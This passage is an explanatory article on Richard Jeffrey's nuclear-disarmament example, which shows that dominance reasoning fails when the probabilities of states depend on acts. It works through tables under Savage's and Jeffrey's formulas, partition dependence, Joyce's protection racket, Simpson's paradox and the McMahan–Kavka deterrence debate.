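# Jeffrey's disarmament example: why dominance reasoning fails when states depend on acts

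## The argument for disarmament and the terms needed to state it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the results depend partly on facts the agent is unsure of. One of its simplest rules, dominance, is to prefer an act that turns out better than the alternatives whatever those facts are. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1926–2002) used an argument for nuclear disarmament to show that this rule can go wrong. A nation must choose between arming itself with nuclear weapons and disarming. If war comes, it will be less terrible without nuclear weapons. If peace holds, it will be better without the expense of the weapons and the danger of accidents. Since there will be either war or peace, the nation does better to disarm. Jeffrey held that this argument is invalid, though each step looks harmless.

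The example comes from the opening chapter of Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (McGraw-Hill, 1965; second edition, University of Chicago Press, 1983). The chapter sets up a Bayesian framework for deliberation, in which the agent's degrees of belief are probabilities, and its fifth section is titled "Dominance, and a Fallacy". Hájek (2004), in *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey*, recalls that Jeffrey once claimed to have had only two good ideas, one of them the theory in this book, which philosophers now call evidential decision theory. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, the theory was originally meant to handle cases in which the states of the world are not independent of the agent's acts. Most of Jeffrey's examples involve more ordinary decisions than whether to disarm. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, lists the disarmament example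 alongside the choice between buying a weekend ticket to the beach and paying by the day, and the choice between red and white wine for a dinner party.

The first edition came out three years after the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union had large nuclear arsenals. Peace campaigners in the West wanted their governments to give up the weapons, while defenders of deterrence wanted to keep them because, they argued, a rival who fears retaliation will not attack.

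### The table

Jeffrey sets out the choice as a table, with the options down the side and the ways things might go along the top. Titelbaum, in the draft textbook chapter *Decision Theory*, gives it these numbers:

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 |

The rows are the *acts*, the options open to the agent, and the columns are the *states*, the ways the world may be. An act and a state together determine the *outcome*, which is how things turn out for the agent. (Jeffrey called a state a "condition" and an outcome a "consequence".) Two acts and two states make four outcomes: a nuclear war, an armed peace, a war without nuclear weapons and a peace without them. The states must form a *partition*, which means that exactly one of them must hold. War and peace form a partition if "peace" means that no war breaks out. "Nuclear war" and "peace" would not, because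 a conventional war would fall under neither.

The number in each cell is a *utility*, which Jeffrey called a "desirability", and it measures how much the agent values that outcome. Equal differences in utility matter equally to the agent, so the step from −100 to −50 is worth as much as the step from 0 to 50. The numbers represent the agent's preferences, not the actual harm a war would do. On the first page of the book, in a passage that Hájek quotes, Jeffrey explains that his probabilities and desirabilities "reflect the agent's actual beliefs and preferences, irrespective of factual or moral justification". Hájek adds that it is not the job of decision theory to find fault even with someone who would rather have the whole world destroyed than a finger scratched. The question in the example is therefore whether an agent with these utilities ought to disarm on the strength of them alone,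 regardless of whether they are admirable or well-informed utilities for a government to have.

Disarming scores higher in both columns partly because of the assumption that the rival nation will follow the first nation's lead. "Arm" therefore means that both sides have nuclear weapons, and "disarm" means that neither does. Without this assumption, a nation that disarmed could end up at war with a nation that still had nuclear weapons, and an agent might well rate that below −100. With the assumption, war is nuclear if the nation arms and conventional if it disarms, and the agent thinks conventional war is half as bad. In peacetime, the weapons cost money and may go off by accident, so the agent rates peace with them at 0 and peace without them at 50. War thus takes 100 off the utility of either act, and disarming adds 50 in either state.

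The argument requires only that the agent rate a war that begins without nuclear weapons as better, by any amount, than a war that begins with them. The gap need not be the 50 in the table, and it may be smaller. *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), a blog post on the second edition of the book, says that disarmed countries would probably start making the weapons again, so disarmament might bring only a temporary easing of tension and fewer accidents. If so, −50 is too hopeful a value for war after disarmament, and the two wars are closer in value than the table shows.

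The table also has no column for Soviet domination, the danger that many opponents of disarmament feared most. The slogan "better red than dead", which spread in the late 1950s, was about that danger. People often credit it to Bertrand Russell, but in 1961 he attributed it to "West German friends of peace". The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which he helped to found, adopted it, while anti-communists preferred "better dead than red". McMahan (1986) treats the old debate over "red" or dead as a conflict between two attitudes, each based on a different fear. Defenders of deterrence could have appealed to the fear of nuclear destruction by arguing that only the threat of retaliation prevented a Soviet nuclear attack. McMahan observes that they did not ordinarily do so, and suggests they knew that this fear naturally leads to opposition to nuclear weapons.

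Some philosophical discussions of deterrence treat domination by the rival superpower, rather than war, as the bad result of disarming. In Titelbaum's version of Jeffrey's example, the bad result is war, whether the nation arms or disarms. If domination is added as a third column in the decision table, disarming still has the better outcome in every column, as long as the nation would rather fall under foreign rule without having paid for an arsenal than after paying for one.

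### The argument and its appeal

One act *dominates* another if its outcome is better in every listed state. Disarming dominates arming in the table, with −50 against −100 if there is war and 50 against 0 if there is peace. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Either there will be war or there will be peace.
2. If there is war, the outcome of disarming is better than the outcome of arming.
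3. If there is peace, the outcome of disarming is better than the outcome of arming.
4. Therefore, disarming is better than arming.

Premise 1 means that war and peace form a partition. Premises 2 and 3 come from the two columns. The agent then reaches the conclusion using what Titelbaum calls the Dominance Principle, on which an agent should prefer one act to another if the first produces a higher-utility outcome in each possible state of the world. A weak form of the principle requires only that the favored act do at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The weak form would work for an agent who thinks the weapons would make no difference to a war, perhaps because both sides would rebuild them at once, but who still prefers a peace without them.

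The argument is attractive partly because the agent needs to know so little. The exact utilities do not matter, as *Commonplaces and Comments 5* makes clear, so long as disarming has the higher utility in each column. The premises also include no estimate of how likely war is, the point on which people in the 1960s were least likely to agree. Someone who expected war within the year and someone who thought it nearly impossible could accept all three premises. The blogger admits to having often argued for disarmament this way, inspired by the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, the 1955 appeal in which Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned of the danger of nuclear war.

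The American statistician Leonard J. Savage defended reasoning of the same form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He described a businessman who is considering buying a piece of property and thinks the outcome of the next presidential election is relevant to the purchase. The businessman first supposes that the Democratic candidate will win, and finds that he would buy. He then supposes that the Republican will win, and finds that he would still buy. So he decides to buy, although he does not know who will win. Savage called the principle behind this decision the sure-thing principle. He thought it all too seldom settles a decision, but he knew of hardly any other principle of choice, outside logic, that finds "such ready acceptance".

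If the businessman would want to buy on learning that the Democrats had won, and also on learning that the Republicans had won, he seems to gain nothing by waiting for the result, since it would not change his mind. The argument for disarmament appears to follow the same reasoning, with disarming in place of buying and war and peace in place of the two election results. A government that would want to be without nuclear weapons whether it knew that war was coming or knew that peace would last seems not to need a forecast before deciding to disarm.

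### Savage's formula

Dominance settles few decisions, because usually each act is better in some states and worse in others. Savage's general method covers those cases as well. It requires, besides utilities, the agent's *credence* in each state, meaning a degree of belief measured as a probability. Credences run from 0 to 1, and over a partition they add up to 1. The expected utility of an act A is then the average of the utilities it might bring, with each weighted by the agent's credence in the state that would bring it:

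EU(A) = P(S₁) × u(A & S₁) + P(S₂) × u(A & S₂) + … + P(Sₙ) × u(A & Sₙ)

Here S₁ to Sₙ are the states in the partition, P(S₁) is the agent's credence in the first state, and u(A & S₁) is the utility of the outcome of performing A in that state. For Savage, a rational agent prefers the act with the highest expected utility. The notation "A & S" treats both acts and states as propositions, which was Jeffrey's approach rather than Savage's, but it makes the two theories easier to compare. In *Decision*, a later restatement of his views, Jeffrey describes any choice as a decision to make some proposition true.

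Titelbaum illustrates the formula with an agent who has a credence of 0.3 in rain and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it has a utility of 0 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, since carrying it unnecessarily is a small nuisance. Leaving it at home has a utility of −10 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Neither act dominates. The expected utility of taking the umbrella is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7, and that of leaving it is 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3, so the agent should take it. This decision depends on the credence in rain, and if that were below 1/11, the agent should leave the umbrella at home.

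In the disarmament table the credence does no such work. Let p be the agent's credence in war, so that the credence in peace is 1 − p. Then, with war and peace as the states:

EU(arm) = p × (−100) + (1 − p) × 0 = −100p

EU(disarm) = p × (−50) + (1 − p) × 50 = 50 − 100p

Subtracting the first line from the second eliminates p and leaves 50, so disarming is exactly 50 ahead whatever the agent's credence in war. At a credence of 0.1, the agent gets −10 for arming and 40 for disarming. At a credence of 0.8, the figures are −80 and −30.

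The lead is constant because disarming is 50 better in each column. Suppose instead that the agent thought a conventional war hardly better than a nuclear one and rated it at −90. The lead would then be 50 − 40p, which shrinks as war becomes more likely but never falls below 10. In general, one act's lead over another in Savage's formula is the average of its leads in the separate columns, weighted by the credences. A dominant act leads in every column, so its average lead is positive, and anyone who ranks acts by the formula will always prefer it. The argument for disarmament is therefore supported by the leading theory of rational choice of the 1950s, as well as by intuition, when war and peace are the states.

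The credences in the formula are unconditional, so P(war) is the agent's confidence that war will come, with nothing supposed about whether the nation arms. A *conditional credence*, written P(S|A), is the agent's credence in a state on the supposition that the agent performs a given act. In Jeffrey's theory, as *Metatickles and Ratificationism* presents it, a conditional probability is a quotient. P(war|arm) is the credence that the nation arms and war comes, divided by the credence that the nation arms. Savage's formula uses neither of the agent's conditional credences in war, P(war|arm) and P(war|disarm). It multiplies both the −100 for arming and the −50 for disarming by the same p.

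## Why the argument fails: arming may change the probability of war

A believer in nuclear deterrence will not accept the same p for both acts, because on this view war is much more likely if the nation disarms than if it arms. *Decision Theory* gives a deterrence advocate these conditional credences:

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Disarm | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Each row adds up to 1, while the columns need not.

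Jeffrey's formula for expected utility has the same form as Savage's, with P(S|A) in place of P(S):

EU(A) = P(S₁|A) × u(A & S₁) + P(S₂|A) × u(A & S₂) + … + P(Sₙ|A) × u(A & Sₙ)

With the advocate's credences and the utilities from the first table, it gives:

EU(arm) = 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10

EU(disarm) = 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30

Arming has an expected utility 20 higher than disarming, although disarming has the higher utility in both columns. The agent still prefers peace without weapons to peace with them. But a nation that disarms will probably get a war, with a utility of −50, while a nation that arms will probably get an armed peace, with a utility of 0.

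Savage's formula goes wrong here because it uses the same credence in war for both acts. Suppose the advocate thinks the nation is as likely to arm as to disarm. The unconditional credence in war is then 0.45, the average of 0.1 and 0.8, and the formula yields −45 for arming and 5 for disarming. But the advocate does not assign war a probability of 0.45 under either act. Savage knew of this limitation and required acts and states to be independent, so he would not have applied his formula to this table.

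### How much deterrence is enough

It is not enough for the advocate that weapons make war less likely. Let a be the agent's credence in war if the nation arms, and d the credence in war if it disarms. Then:

EU(arm) = −100a

EU(disarm) = 50 − 100d

Arming is better when −100a is greater than 50 − 100d, or when d − a is greater than 0.5. An agent with these utilities should therefore arm only if arming cuts the probability of war by more than 0.5. The advocate in the table believes arming cuts it by 0.7. Someone who puts the probability of war at 0.4 if the nation arms and 0.8 if it disarms believes that arming halves the risk, but should still disarm, because the expected utility of arming is −40 and that of disarming is −30. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8, the two acts tie at −30.

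The threshold depends on the utilities, because it is the 50 that disarming adds in either state divided by the 100 that war takes away. If the weapons were so cheap and safe that giving them up added only 5 in either state, cutting the probability of war by more than 0.05 would justify keeping them. The value of a conventional war also matters. If the probability of war is 0.1 when the nation arms, an agent who rates war after disarmament at −50 should arm if the probability of war after disarmament exceeds 0.6, but that figure falls to about 0.43 if the agent rates such a war at −90.

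### The missing premise

These calculations show that the disarmament argument is invalid, not that nations ought to have nuclear weapons. The deterrence advocate's credences may be badly mistaken, and the agent with credences of 0.4 and 0.8 ought to disarm, as the argument concludes. In *Decision*, Jeffrey counts an argument about preferences as valid if its conclusion is true under every assignment of probabilities and utilities that makes all its premises true. The advocate's assignment makes the argument's three premises true and its conclusion false, which is enough to make the argument invalid even if many other agents ought to disarm.

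The argument is invalid because premises 2 and 3 compare outcomes while the conclusion compares acts, so it only looks like a proof by cases. If we rewrote premise 2 as the claim that disarming is the better *act* if there is war, and changed premise 3 in the same way, the argument would have the form of a proof by cases, but the utility table alone would no longer support its premises. Charlow (2022), in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*, defends a more radical treatment of such puzzles. He understands logical commitment in normative terms, so that the premises of a spurious dominance argument do not commit anyone to its conclusion.

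Jeffrey thinks the argument lacks a premise. In a passage that *Commonplaces and Comments 5* quotes, he writes that the dominant act is the better one if the probabilities of the conditions are "the same, no matter which act is performed". This phrase could be about evidence or about influence, but the two readings agree as long as the agent thinks that arming prevents war. If the probabilities are the same, then d equals a, Jeffrey's formula gives the same results as Savage's, and the expected utility of disarming is 50 higher than that of arming. Adding the premise that the probabilities are the same makes the argument valid for any utilities that favor disarming in both columns. With the utilities in the table, the weaker premise that arming cuts the probability of war by less than 0.5 is enough.

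The repaired argument keeps part of the original's appeal because the agent still doesn't need to estimate how likely war is. The agent only has to believe that war is equally likely whether or not their country arms. But the two sides in the debate over deterrence disagreed about this assumption.

### Arguing about the probabilities

Jeffrey saw that an advocate of disarmament could try to defend the missing premise that arming doesn't change the probability of war. *Commonplaces and Comments 5* reports that the advocate might grant that deterrence makes war less likely in one way, but reply that it makes accidental war more likely, so the two effects cancel out. An accident that starts a war moves the nation from the peace column to the war column, unlike the accidents that already lower the utility of an armed peace.

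In the deterrence advocate's table, arming cuts the probability of war by 0.7, from 0.8 to 0.1. Suppose the 0.1 covers only deliberate attacks. Accidental war would have to add 0.7 to cancel the reduction, but disarming becomes the better act once it adds more than 0.2. At exactly 0.2, the total probability of war after arming is 0.3 and the two acts tie.

In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan argues at length about the probabilities and concludes that the United States would do better to give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally and rely on nonnuclear defense than to continue its policy of the time. Unlike Jeffrey's example, his argument does not assume that the rival will also disarm. He compares two bad outcomes, a large nuclear war and Soviet domination, and holds that the war would be much worse, above all because it might mean that there are no future generations. He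 grants that deterrence has a high probability of preventing Soviet domination, but thinks it also has a significant probability of leading to nuclear war within, say, thirty years. He argues that disarming would not raise the risk of domination by significantly more than it would lower the risk of nuclear war.

Much of the essay defends these estimates. Deterrence had led both sides to build missiles that could destroy the other's missiles, which gave each a reason to strike first. False alarms were common, and one side might launch because it wrongly believed it was under attack. Other countries were acquiring nuclear weapons out of fear of those that had them, and politicians stirred up hatred of the enemy to win support for arms programs. A disarmed United States could not launch a first strike, and the Soviet Union would have no American missiles to destroy by striking first. If a Soviet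 missile went off by accident, the United States would not retaliate, so the accident would not escalate.

An obvious objection is that a disarmed country cannot deter a nuclear attack. McMahan finds only one plausible reason for the Soviet Union to attack such a country, the hope of forcing a surrender with nuclear threats or a few strikes. He counts this as a risk of domination, because by "nuclear war" he means the extensive use of nuclear weapons. This definition makes it easier to defend the claim that disarming reduces the risk of nuclear war, but only because it counts the danger as a risk of domination instead. McMahan accepts this, and says that how much more likely domination would become is "a matter of speculation". To the fear that disarmament would encourage conventional war in Europe, he answers that strong conventional forces and the possibility of American rearmament would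 deter it. Jeffrey's example counts conventional war as war, so a reader could agree with McMahan about nuclear war and still think that disarming makes war more likely.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka, McMahan's main opponent on the choice between disasters, held that when people can rank the probabilities and utilities but have no reliable numbers for them, they should choose the option with the lowest probability of disaster of any kind. He thought this favored deterrence. Some invented numbers show how he and McMahan could disagree. Suppose that deterrence carries a 0.20 probability of nuclear war and a 0.05 probability of domination, and that disarming carries 0.05 and 0.22. Deterrence then has the lower total probability of disaster, 0.25 against 0.27. But if nuclear war has a utility of −100, domination −50 and the status quo 0, disarming has the higher expected utility, −16 against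 −22.5. McMahan also doubts that deterrence has the lower total probability. On either approach, the case for disarming depends on how likely the disasters are under each policy, which the dominance argument leaves out.

### A valid form of dominance

Jeffrey did keep one principle that he called "dominance". *Subjective Probability: The Real Thing*, his last book, came out in 2004, after his death, and contains this pattern:

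1. A-and-B is preferred to C.
2. A-and-not-B is preferred to C.
3. Therefore, A is preferred to C.

The pattern is valid because of an averaging rule that Jeffrey proves in *Decision*. If two propositions are incompatible, the utility of "one or the other" is a weighted average of their separate utilities, so it cannot be higher than both or lower than both. Performing A means performing it with B either true or false. The expected utility of A is therefore the average of the utilities of A-and-B and A-and-not-B, weighted by P(B|A) and P(not-B|A). If both utilities are higher than C's, their average is also higher, whether or not B depends on A.

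Now let A be disarming, B war and C arming. For the deterrence advocate, arming has an expected utility of −10. Disarming with peace (50) ranks above arming, but disarming with war (−50) ranks below it. The first premise is false, so the advocate can accept the pattern and still arm.

The invalid argument compares war after disarming (−50) with war after arming (−100). The valid pattern compares war after disarming with the act of arming as a whole, including the good chance that arming will keep the peace. To make this comparison, the agent must already have an opinion about how likely war is if the nation arms. If the agent puts that probability at 0.6, arming is worth −60 and both premises of the valid pattern are true. The agent should then disarm even if disarming would make war certain, because a conventional war at −50 is still better than arming at −60.

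### Students, elections and Simpson's paradox

The mistake is easier to see when less is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so it is better not to study. *Decision Theory* gives him a utility of 18 for studying and passing, 20 for passing without studying, −5 for studying and failing, and −3 for failing without studying. Not studying is better by 2 whether he passes or fails.

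Almost nobody would accept this argument, because studying makes a student more likely to pass. If his chance of passing is 0.9 when he studies and 0.5 when he does not, Jeffrey's formula gives 15.7 for studying and 8.5 for not studying. Passing is worth 23 more than failing whether or not he studies, so studying is the better act if it raises his chance of passing by more than 2/23, or about 0.09, as most studying does. Disarmament is a harder case because the threshold is 0.5 and people disagree about whether weapons prevent war, but the two arguments have the same form. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that the formula with conditional credences is correct even when the states are not independent of the act.

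Jeffrey later turned Savage's own businessman example into a case of the same kind. In Pearl's (2016) retelling in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, the election is for mayor, and the businessman thinks that buying the property would improve the chances of the Democrat, who he believes would be a disaster for the city. Buying would be a good deal after the election, whoever had won, but it could be a terrible one beforehand because it might help elect the Democrat. It makes sense for him to wait for the result, even though he knows he will want to buy either way. Likewise, a government might want to disarm both if it knew that peace would last and if it knew that war was coming, yet have good reason to keep its weapons while it doesn't know which will happen.

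Statisticians know a similar reversal as Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 article by E. H. Simpson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives his figures for patients who recovered with and without a treatment:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 of 13 (62%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Women | 12 of 27 (44%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| All patients | 20 of 40 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

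Treated patients did better than untreated patients among both men and women, but no better overall. Men recovered more often than women with or without the treatment, and only 13 of the 40 treated patients were men, compared with 7 of the 12 untreated patients. Each group's overall recovery rate is an average weighted by the number of men and women, so the lower rate for women counts for more in the treated group. With other numbers, the advantage can reverse. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a larger share of people with known cases died in Italy than in China, although the share was larger in China within every age group.

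In the disarmament example, war and peace take the place of the two sexes, and utilities replace the recovery rates. Disarming does better within each state, but war has a weight of 0.8 in the average for disarming and only 0.1 in the average for arming. If war were equally likely under both acts, disarming would keep its advantage overall, just as the treatment would if men made up the same share of the treated and untreated groups. A reversal is also impossible when the lowest rate in one group is higher than the highest rate in the other. Disarming would therefore win whatever the probabilities if even a war without nuclear weapons were better than an armed peace, but in Jeffrey's example such a war has a utility of −50 and an armed peace has a utility of 0.

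The statistician Colin Blyth showed in 1972 how to turn any reversal of this kind into a choice. With the Covid-19 figures, a gambler chooses whether a patient will be drawn at random from the Italian or the Chinese cases, and bets that the patient survived. A gambler who knew the patient's age group would always choose Italy, but one who did not know it should choose China. Blyth took such bets to refute the sure-thing principle, or at least to limit it. *Simpson's Paradox: A Logically Benign, Empirically Treacherous Hydra* rejects the alleged counterexamples as spurious. Pearl reports that Savage was at first concerned about Blyth's game and later denied that it was a counterexample. Pearl thinks it is one, at least to the principle as Savage worded it, because that wording does not require the unknown fact to be equally probable under both acts. In the bet, choosing Italy makes it more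 likely that the patient is old.

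## Redrawing the states: Savage's repair and Joyce's protection racket

Savage's theory requires states that do not depend on the acts, so a defender can reply that war and peace were the wrong states to use. If deterrence works, war should be part of the outcome, and the states should be facts that the decision cannot affect. Savage's formula needs no change once the states are redrawn this way.

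### Four states instead of two

One way to find such columns is to ask what would happen under each act. If the nation armed, there would be either war or peace, and the same is true if it disarmed, which makes four combinations. The deterrence advocate, whose credence in war is 0.1 if the nation arms and 0.8 if it disarms, could fill in the new table like this:

| | War either way | War only if it disarms | War only if it arms | Peace either way |
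|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Arm | −100 | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | −50 | 50 | 50 |

The four utilities are the same as before. In the state where war would come only if the nation disarmed, arming leads to an armed peace (0) and disarming leads to a conventional war (−50). The nation's choice determines which of the two outcomes in a column it gets, but not which column it is in.

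Disarming no longer dominates. It is still better by 50 if war would come either way or peace would hold either way, and better by 150 if only arming would bring war. But it is worse by 50 if only disarming would bring war, and the advocate has a credence of 0.7 in that state. Savage's formula now gives:

EU(arm) = 0.1 × (−100) + 0.7 × 0 + 0 × (−100) + 0.2 × 0 = −10

EU(disarm) = 0.1 × (−50) + 0.7 × (−50) + 0 × 50 + 0.2 × 50 = −30

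Jeffrey's formula gave these same figures when the states were war and peace. The old table left out the comparison that a believer in deterrence thinks matters most, between an armed peace and the war that disarming would have brought.

An agent who is certain that the weapons would not prevent a war can delete the column labeled "war only if the nation disarms." Disarming is better in each of the three remaining columns, so the dominance argument works for this agent, but it relies on the agent having already rejected deterrence.

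The advocate's original credences do not determine all four numbers in the new table, only that the two columns with war after arming add up to 0.1 and the two with war after disarming add up to 0.8. Credences of 0.05, 0.75, 0.05 and 0.15 would also fit and would still yield −10 and −30. The zero in the table means that the advocate sees no chance that the weapons themselves would cause a war. Someone worried about accidental war would replace it with a positive number.

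### Partition dependence

Savage's formula puts disarming 50 ahead of arming when the states are war and peace, but puts arming 20 ahead when the four new states are used. The agent's beliefs and preferences are the same in both cases, and both lists of states are partitions. Anyone who uses the formula must therefore start with a *Savage partition*, one whose states do not depend on the acts.

The same restriction applies to dominance. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, advise looking for a partition in which the probability of each column does not depend on the act and one act is better in every column. For the deterrence advocate, the war-and-peace table fails the first condition and the four-state table fails the second.

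Jeffrey's formula gives −10 and −30 on both tables. On the four-state table it agrees with Savage's line by line, because the advocate's credence in each state is the same whether the nation arms or disarms. But Jeffrey's formula also works for partitions unsuitable for Savage's, and splitting one state in two is the easiest way to see why.

Suppose the −50 for war after disarmament covers two possibilities. Both sides might fight to the end without nuclear weapons, which the agent rates at −40, or they might rebuild the weapons during the war, which the agent rates at −80. The agent thinks a war after disarmament has a 0.75 probability of staying conventional, so the average is 0.75 × (−40) + 0.25 × (−80) = −50, as in the table. Suppose each kind of war now gets its own column. On the supposition that the nation disarms, the agent's credence in a war that stays conventional is 0.8 × 0.75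 = 0.6, and the credence in a war with rebuilt weapons is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The two columns contribute −24 and −16, which total −40, the same as the 0.8 × (−50) from the single column for war.

In general, if a state S divides into S₁ and S₂, Jeffrey's averaging rule gives the utility of performing A in S:

u(A & S) = P(S₁|A & S) × u(A & S₁) + P(S₂|A & S) × u(A & S₂)

Jeffrey's formula multiplies this by P(S|A). Since P(S|A) × P(S₁|A & S) is just P(S₁|A), and likewise for S₂, the term for S equals the sum of the terms for S₁ and S₂. Splitting a state therefore never changes an act's expected utility. Any two partitions must then give an act the same expected utility, even when neither is a finer version of the other, because splitting every state in each partition by the states in the other produces the same list from both.

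Savage's formula multiplies the average by P(S) instead. The product P(S) × P(S₁|A & S) equals P(S₁) only if, within S, the act makes no difference to how likely S₁ is. If disarming changes how likely a war is to be nuclear, splitting "war" into two columns can change the result.

Jeffrey's formula can even use states that include the acts. In *Decision*, Jeffrey discusses a difficulty for von Neumann and Morgenstern, who gave each state one utility whatever the agent did. But someone might prefer gaining $1,000 by work to gaining it by theft. Jeffrey's solution is to treat these as two separate states. In the disarmament example, the states become a nuclear war, a conventional war, an armed peace and an unarmed peace, with utilities of −100, −50, 0 and 50. If the nation arms, the advocate's credences in them are 0.1, 0, 0.9 and 0. If it disarms, they are 0, 0.8, 0 and 0.2. The expected utilities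 are again −10 and −30. Savage's formula cannot use this table, because it would need a utility for disarming in a state where the nation is armed.

In *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, the philosopher James Joyce (2000) calls this property of Jeffrey's formula *partition invariance* and thinks that every reasonable theory of rational choice must have it. He argues that Savage's formula is sure to be correct only for "grand world" decisions, in which the act and the state together settle everything the agent cares about. People actually face "small world" decisions, whose descriptions leave much unsettled.

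The four-state table is still a small-world table, because the outcome valued at −50 leaves open whether the two sides rebuild their weapons, how long the war lasts and who wins. To get that number, the agent has to average over these possibilities using credences conditional on both the act and the state, which is Jeffrey's method. Someone who repairs the columns Savage's way may therefore still need Jeffrey's averaging to fill in the cells. Joyce rejects Jeffrey's rule for choosing acts but keeps the averaging as the correct account of how an agent should value prospects.

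### The protection racket

Joyce's earlier book, *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), contains a parallel to the disarmament example in which the probabilities are hardly in dispute. A driver who is late for an important meeting has to park in a rough neighborhood. A man offers to "protect" the car for $10. The driver has heard that people who refuse this offer come back to a smashed windshield, while people who pay find the car as they left it. A new windshield costs $400. In dollars, the table is:

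| | Windshield smashed | Not smashed |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −410 | −10 |
| Refuse | −400 | 0 |

Refusing is $10 better in both columns, so by dominance the driver should refuse. Joyce finds this absurd, because refusing gets the windshield smashed. The driver should pay now and go to the police later.

If the driver fully believes the rumor and values only the money, Jeffrey's formula gives −10 for paying and −400 for refusing. Paying is still the better act if the driver is much less sure, as long as it cuts the probability of a smashed windshield by more than 10/400, or 0.025. The threshold for arming was 0.5, so a weak belief in deterrence would not justify the weapons, even though an equally weak belief in the threat justifies paying the $10.

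Savage's defender can redraw this table too. In the four new states, the windshield would be smashed whether or not the driver pays, only if the driver refuses, only if the driver pays, or not at all. The driver is nearly certain that the second state holds, where paying costs $10 and refusing costs $400, so Savage's formula favors paying.

Both theories can therefore reach the right answer. A driver in a hurry would naturally think of the windshield as either smashed or intact. Jeffrey's formula can use those states directly, but to use Savage's, the driver must first replace them. This fits Joyce's later claim that only a partition-invariant theory can handle decisions as people face them.

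Shakespeare's Henry V makes the same mistake as the driver who refuses. Before the battle of Agincourt, Westmoreland wishes for more troops. The king replies that if the English are to die, they are already enough of a loss to their country, and if they are to live, "the fewer men, the greater share of honor". *Decision Theory* cites the speech as similarly poor reasoning. A redrawn table would have a column for the case where the English would win only with reinforcements.

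### Can an agent always find independent states?

Jeffrey doubted that agents could always meet Savage's requirement. *Decision Theory* reports that he observed people often analyzing real decisions using states that depend on their acts, and worried that they might be unable to identify any that do not. For a government choosing whether to arm, even facts that seem outside its control may depend on its choice. The rival's intentions may change in response, and the government's radar may become more reliable if the government spends money on it.

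The government can build states out of what would happen under each act, as in the four-state table, so it doesn't have to discover independent facts of this kind. The rival's intentions may depend on whether the nation arms, but the nation's choice doesn't affect how they depend on it. David Lewis called a full specification of how the things an agent cares about depend on the available acts a "dependency hypothesis". The method is mechanical, but the tables can become large. With three acts (arming, disarming and freezing the arsenal at its present size) and three possible results (nuclear war, conventional war and peace), there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states.

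To use the four-state table, the agent needs credences in conditionals, such as "if the nation disarmed, there would be war", and in pairs of them, such as the claim that war would come if the nation disarmed but not if it armed. An agent with no view on how to divide the credences among the columns can choose any division with the right totals, as the two versions of the advocate's table show. This weakens Jeffrey's objection, but it also means that the extra detail adds nothing to the decision, because the two totals, 0.1 and 0.8, were already enough for Jeffrey's formula.

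The four states also may not always form a partition. They do so only if, for each act, either war would follow or peace would follow, a principle philosophers call conditional excluded middle. If disarming would leave war or peace to chance, perhaps neither "war would follow" nor "peace would follow" is true of it, and then none of the four states describes the world.

States about how well deterrence works avoid this problem. Schmidtz and Wright use similar states for a smoker who reasons that smoking is enjoyable whether or not it ends in cancer. They replace "will get cancer" and "won't get cancer" with "smoking causes cancer" and "smoking doesn't cause cancer". The smoker's choice doesn't affect which of these is true. Smoking also no longer dominates, because if it causes cancer, it is the worse act, assuming health is worth more than the pleasure.

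For the disarmament example, suppose the advocate is 0.8 confident that weapons deter well and 0.2 confident that they deter poorly, with these probabilities of war:

| | Weapons deter well | Weapons deter poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of war if the nation arms | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Probability of war if the nation disarms | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Expected utility of arming | −5 | −30 |
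| Expected utility of disarming | −40 | 10 |

Arming is better if weapons deter well, and disarming is better if they deter poorly. Averaging over the columns again gives −10 for arming and −30 for disarming. This table assumes only facts about how probable war would be after each act, not facts about whether it would follow. Its columns also differ in how well weapons deter, which is the main question in the dispute over deterrence. But the numbers in its cells are again averages that depend on the act, so the agent still uses something like Jeffrey's method within each state.

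All these repairs require causal judgment. Skyrms points out that an agent needs it to identify states that the acts don't influence, whereas Jeffrey meant his system to do without causal notions. But Skyrms also notes that Jeffrey's system still requires some causal judgment, because its user must decide which propositions count as acts, meaning those the agent can make true at will.

An agent who uses credences in conditionals instead of a special partition still has to make the same causal judgment. In *Decision theory and partition dependence*, an online discussion, one participant objects that the difference is therefore only cosmetic. The agent has to separate what the act affects from what it does not, either openly, by choosing the states, or implicitly, by assigning credences to the conditionals. Still, the conditionals may be easier to start from, since a government that cannot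 list any facts beyond its influence may already have opinions about what its rival would do if the government disarmed.

Both methods lead the deterrence advocate to the same decision. The advocate thinks that disarming would cause war, so the credence that war would come if the nation disarmed and the credence in war on the supposition that it disarms are both 0.8.

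## When an act is evidence for a state but does not influence it

These two credences can differ because an act may be a sign that war is coming without helping to cause it. Similarly, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads again, although the first toss has no effect on the second. Jeffrey's missing premise, that the probabilities of war and peace are the same whichever act the nation performs, therefore has two readings.

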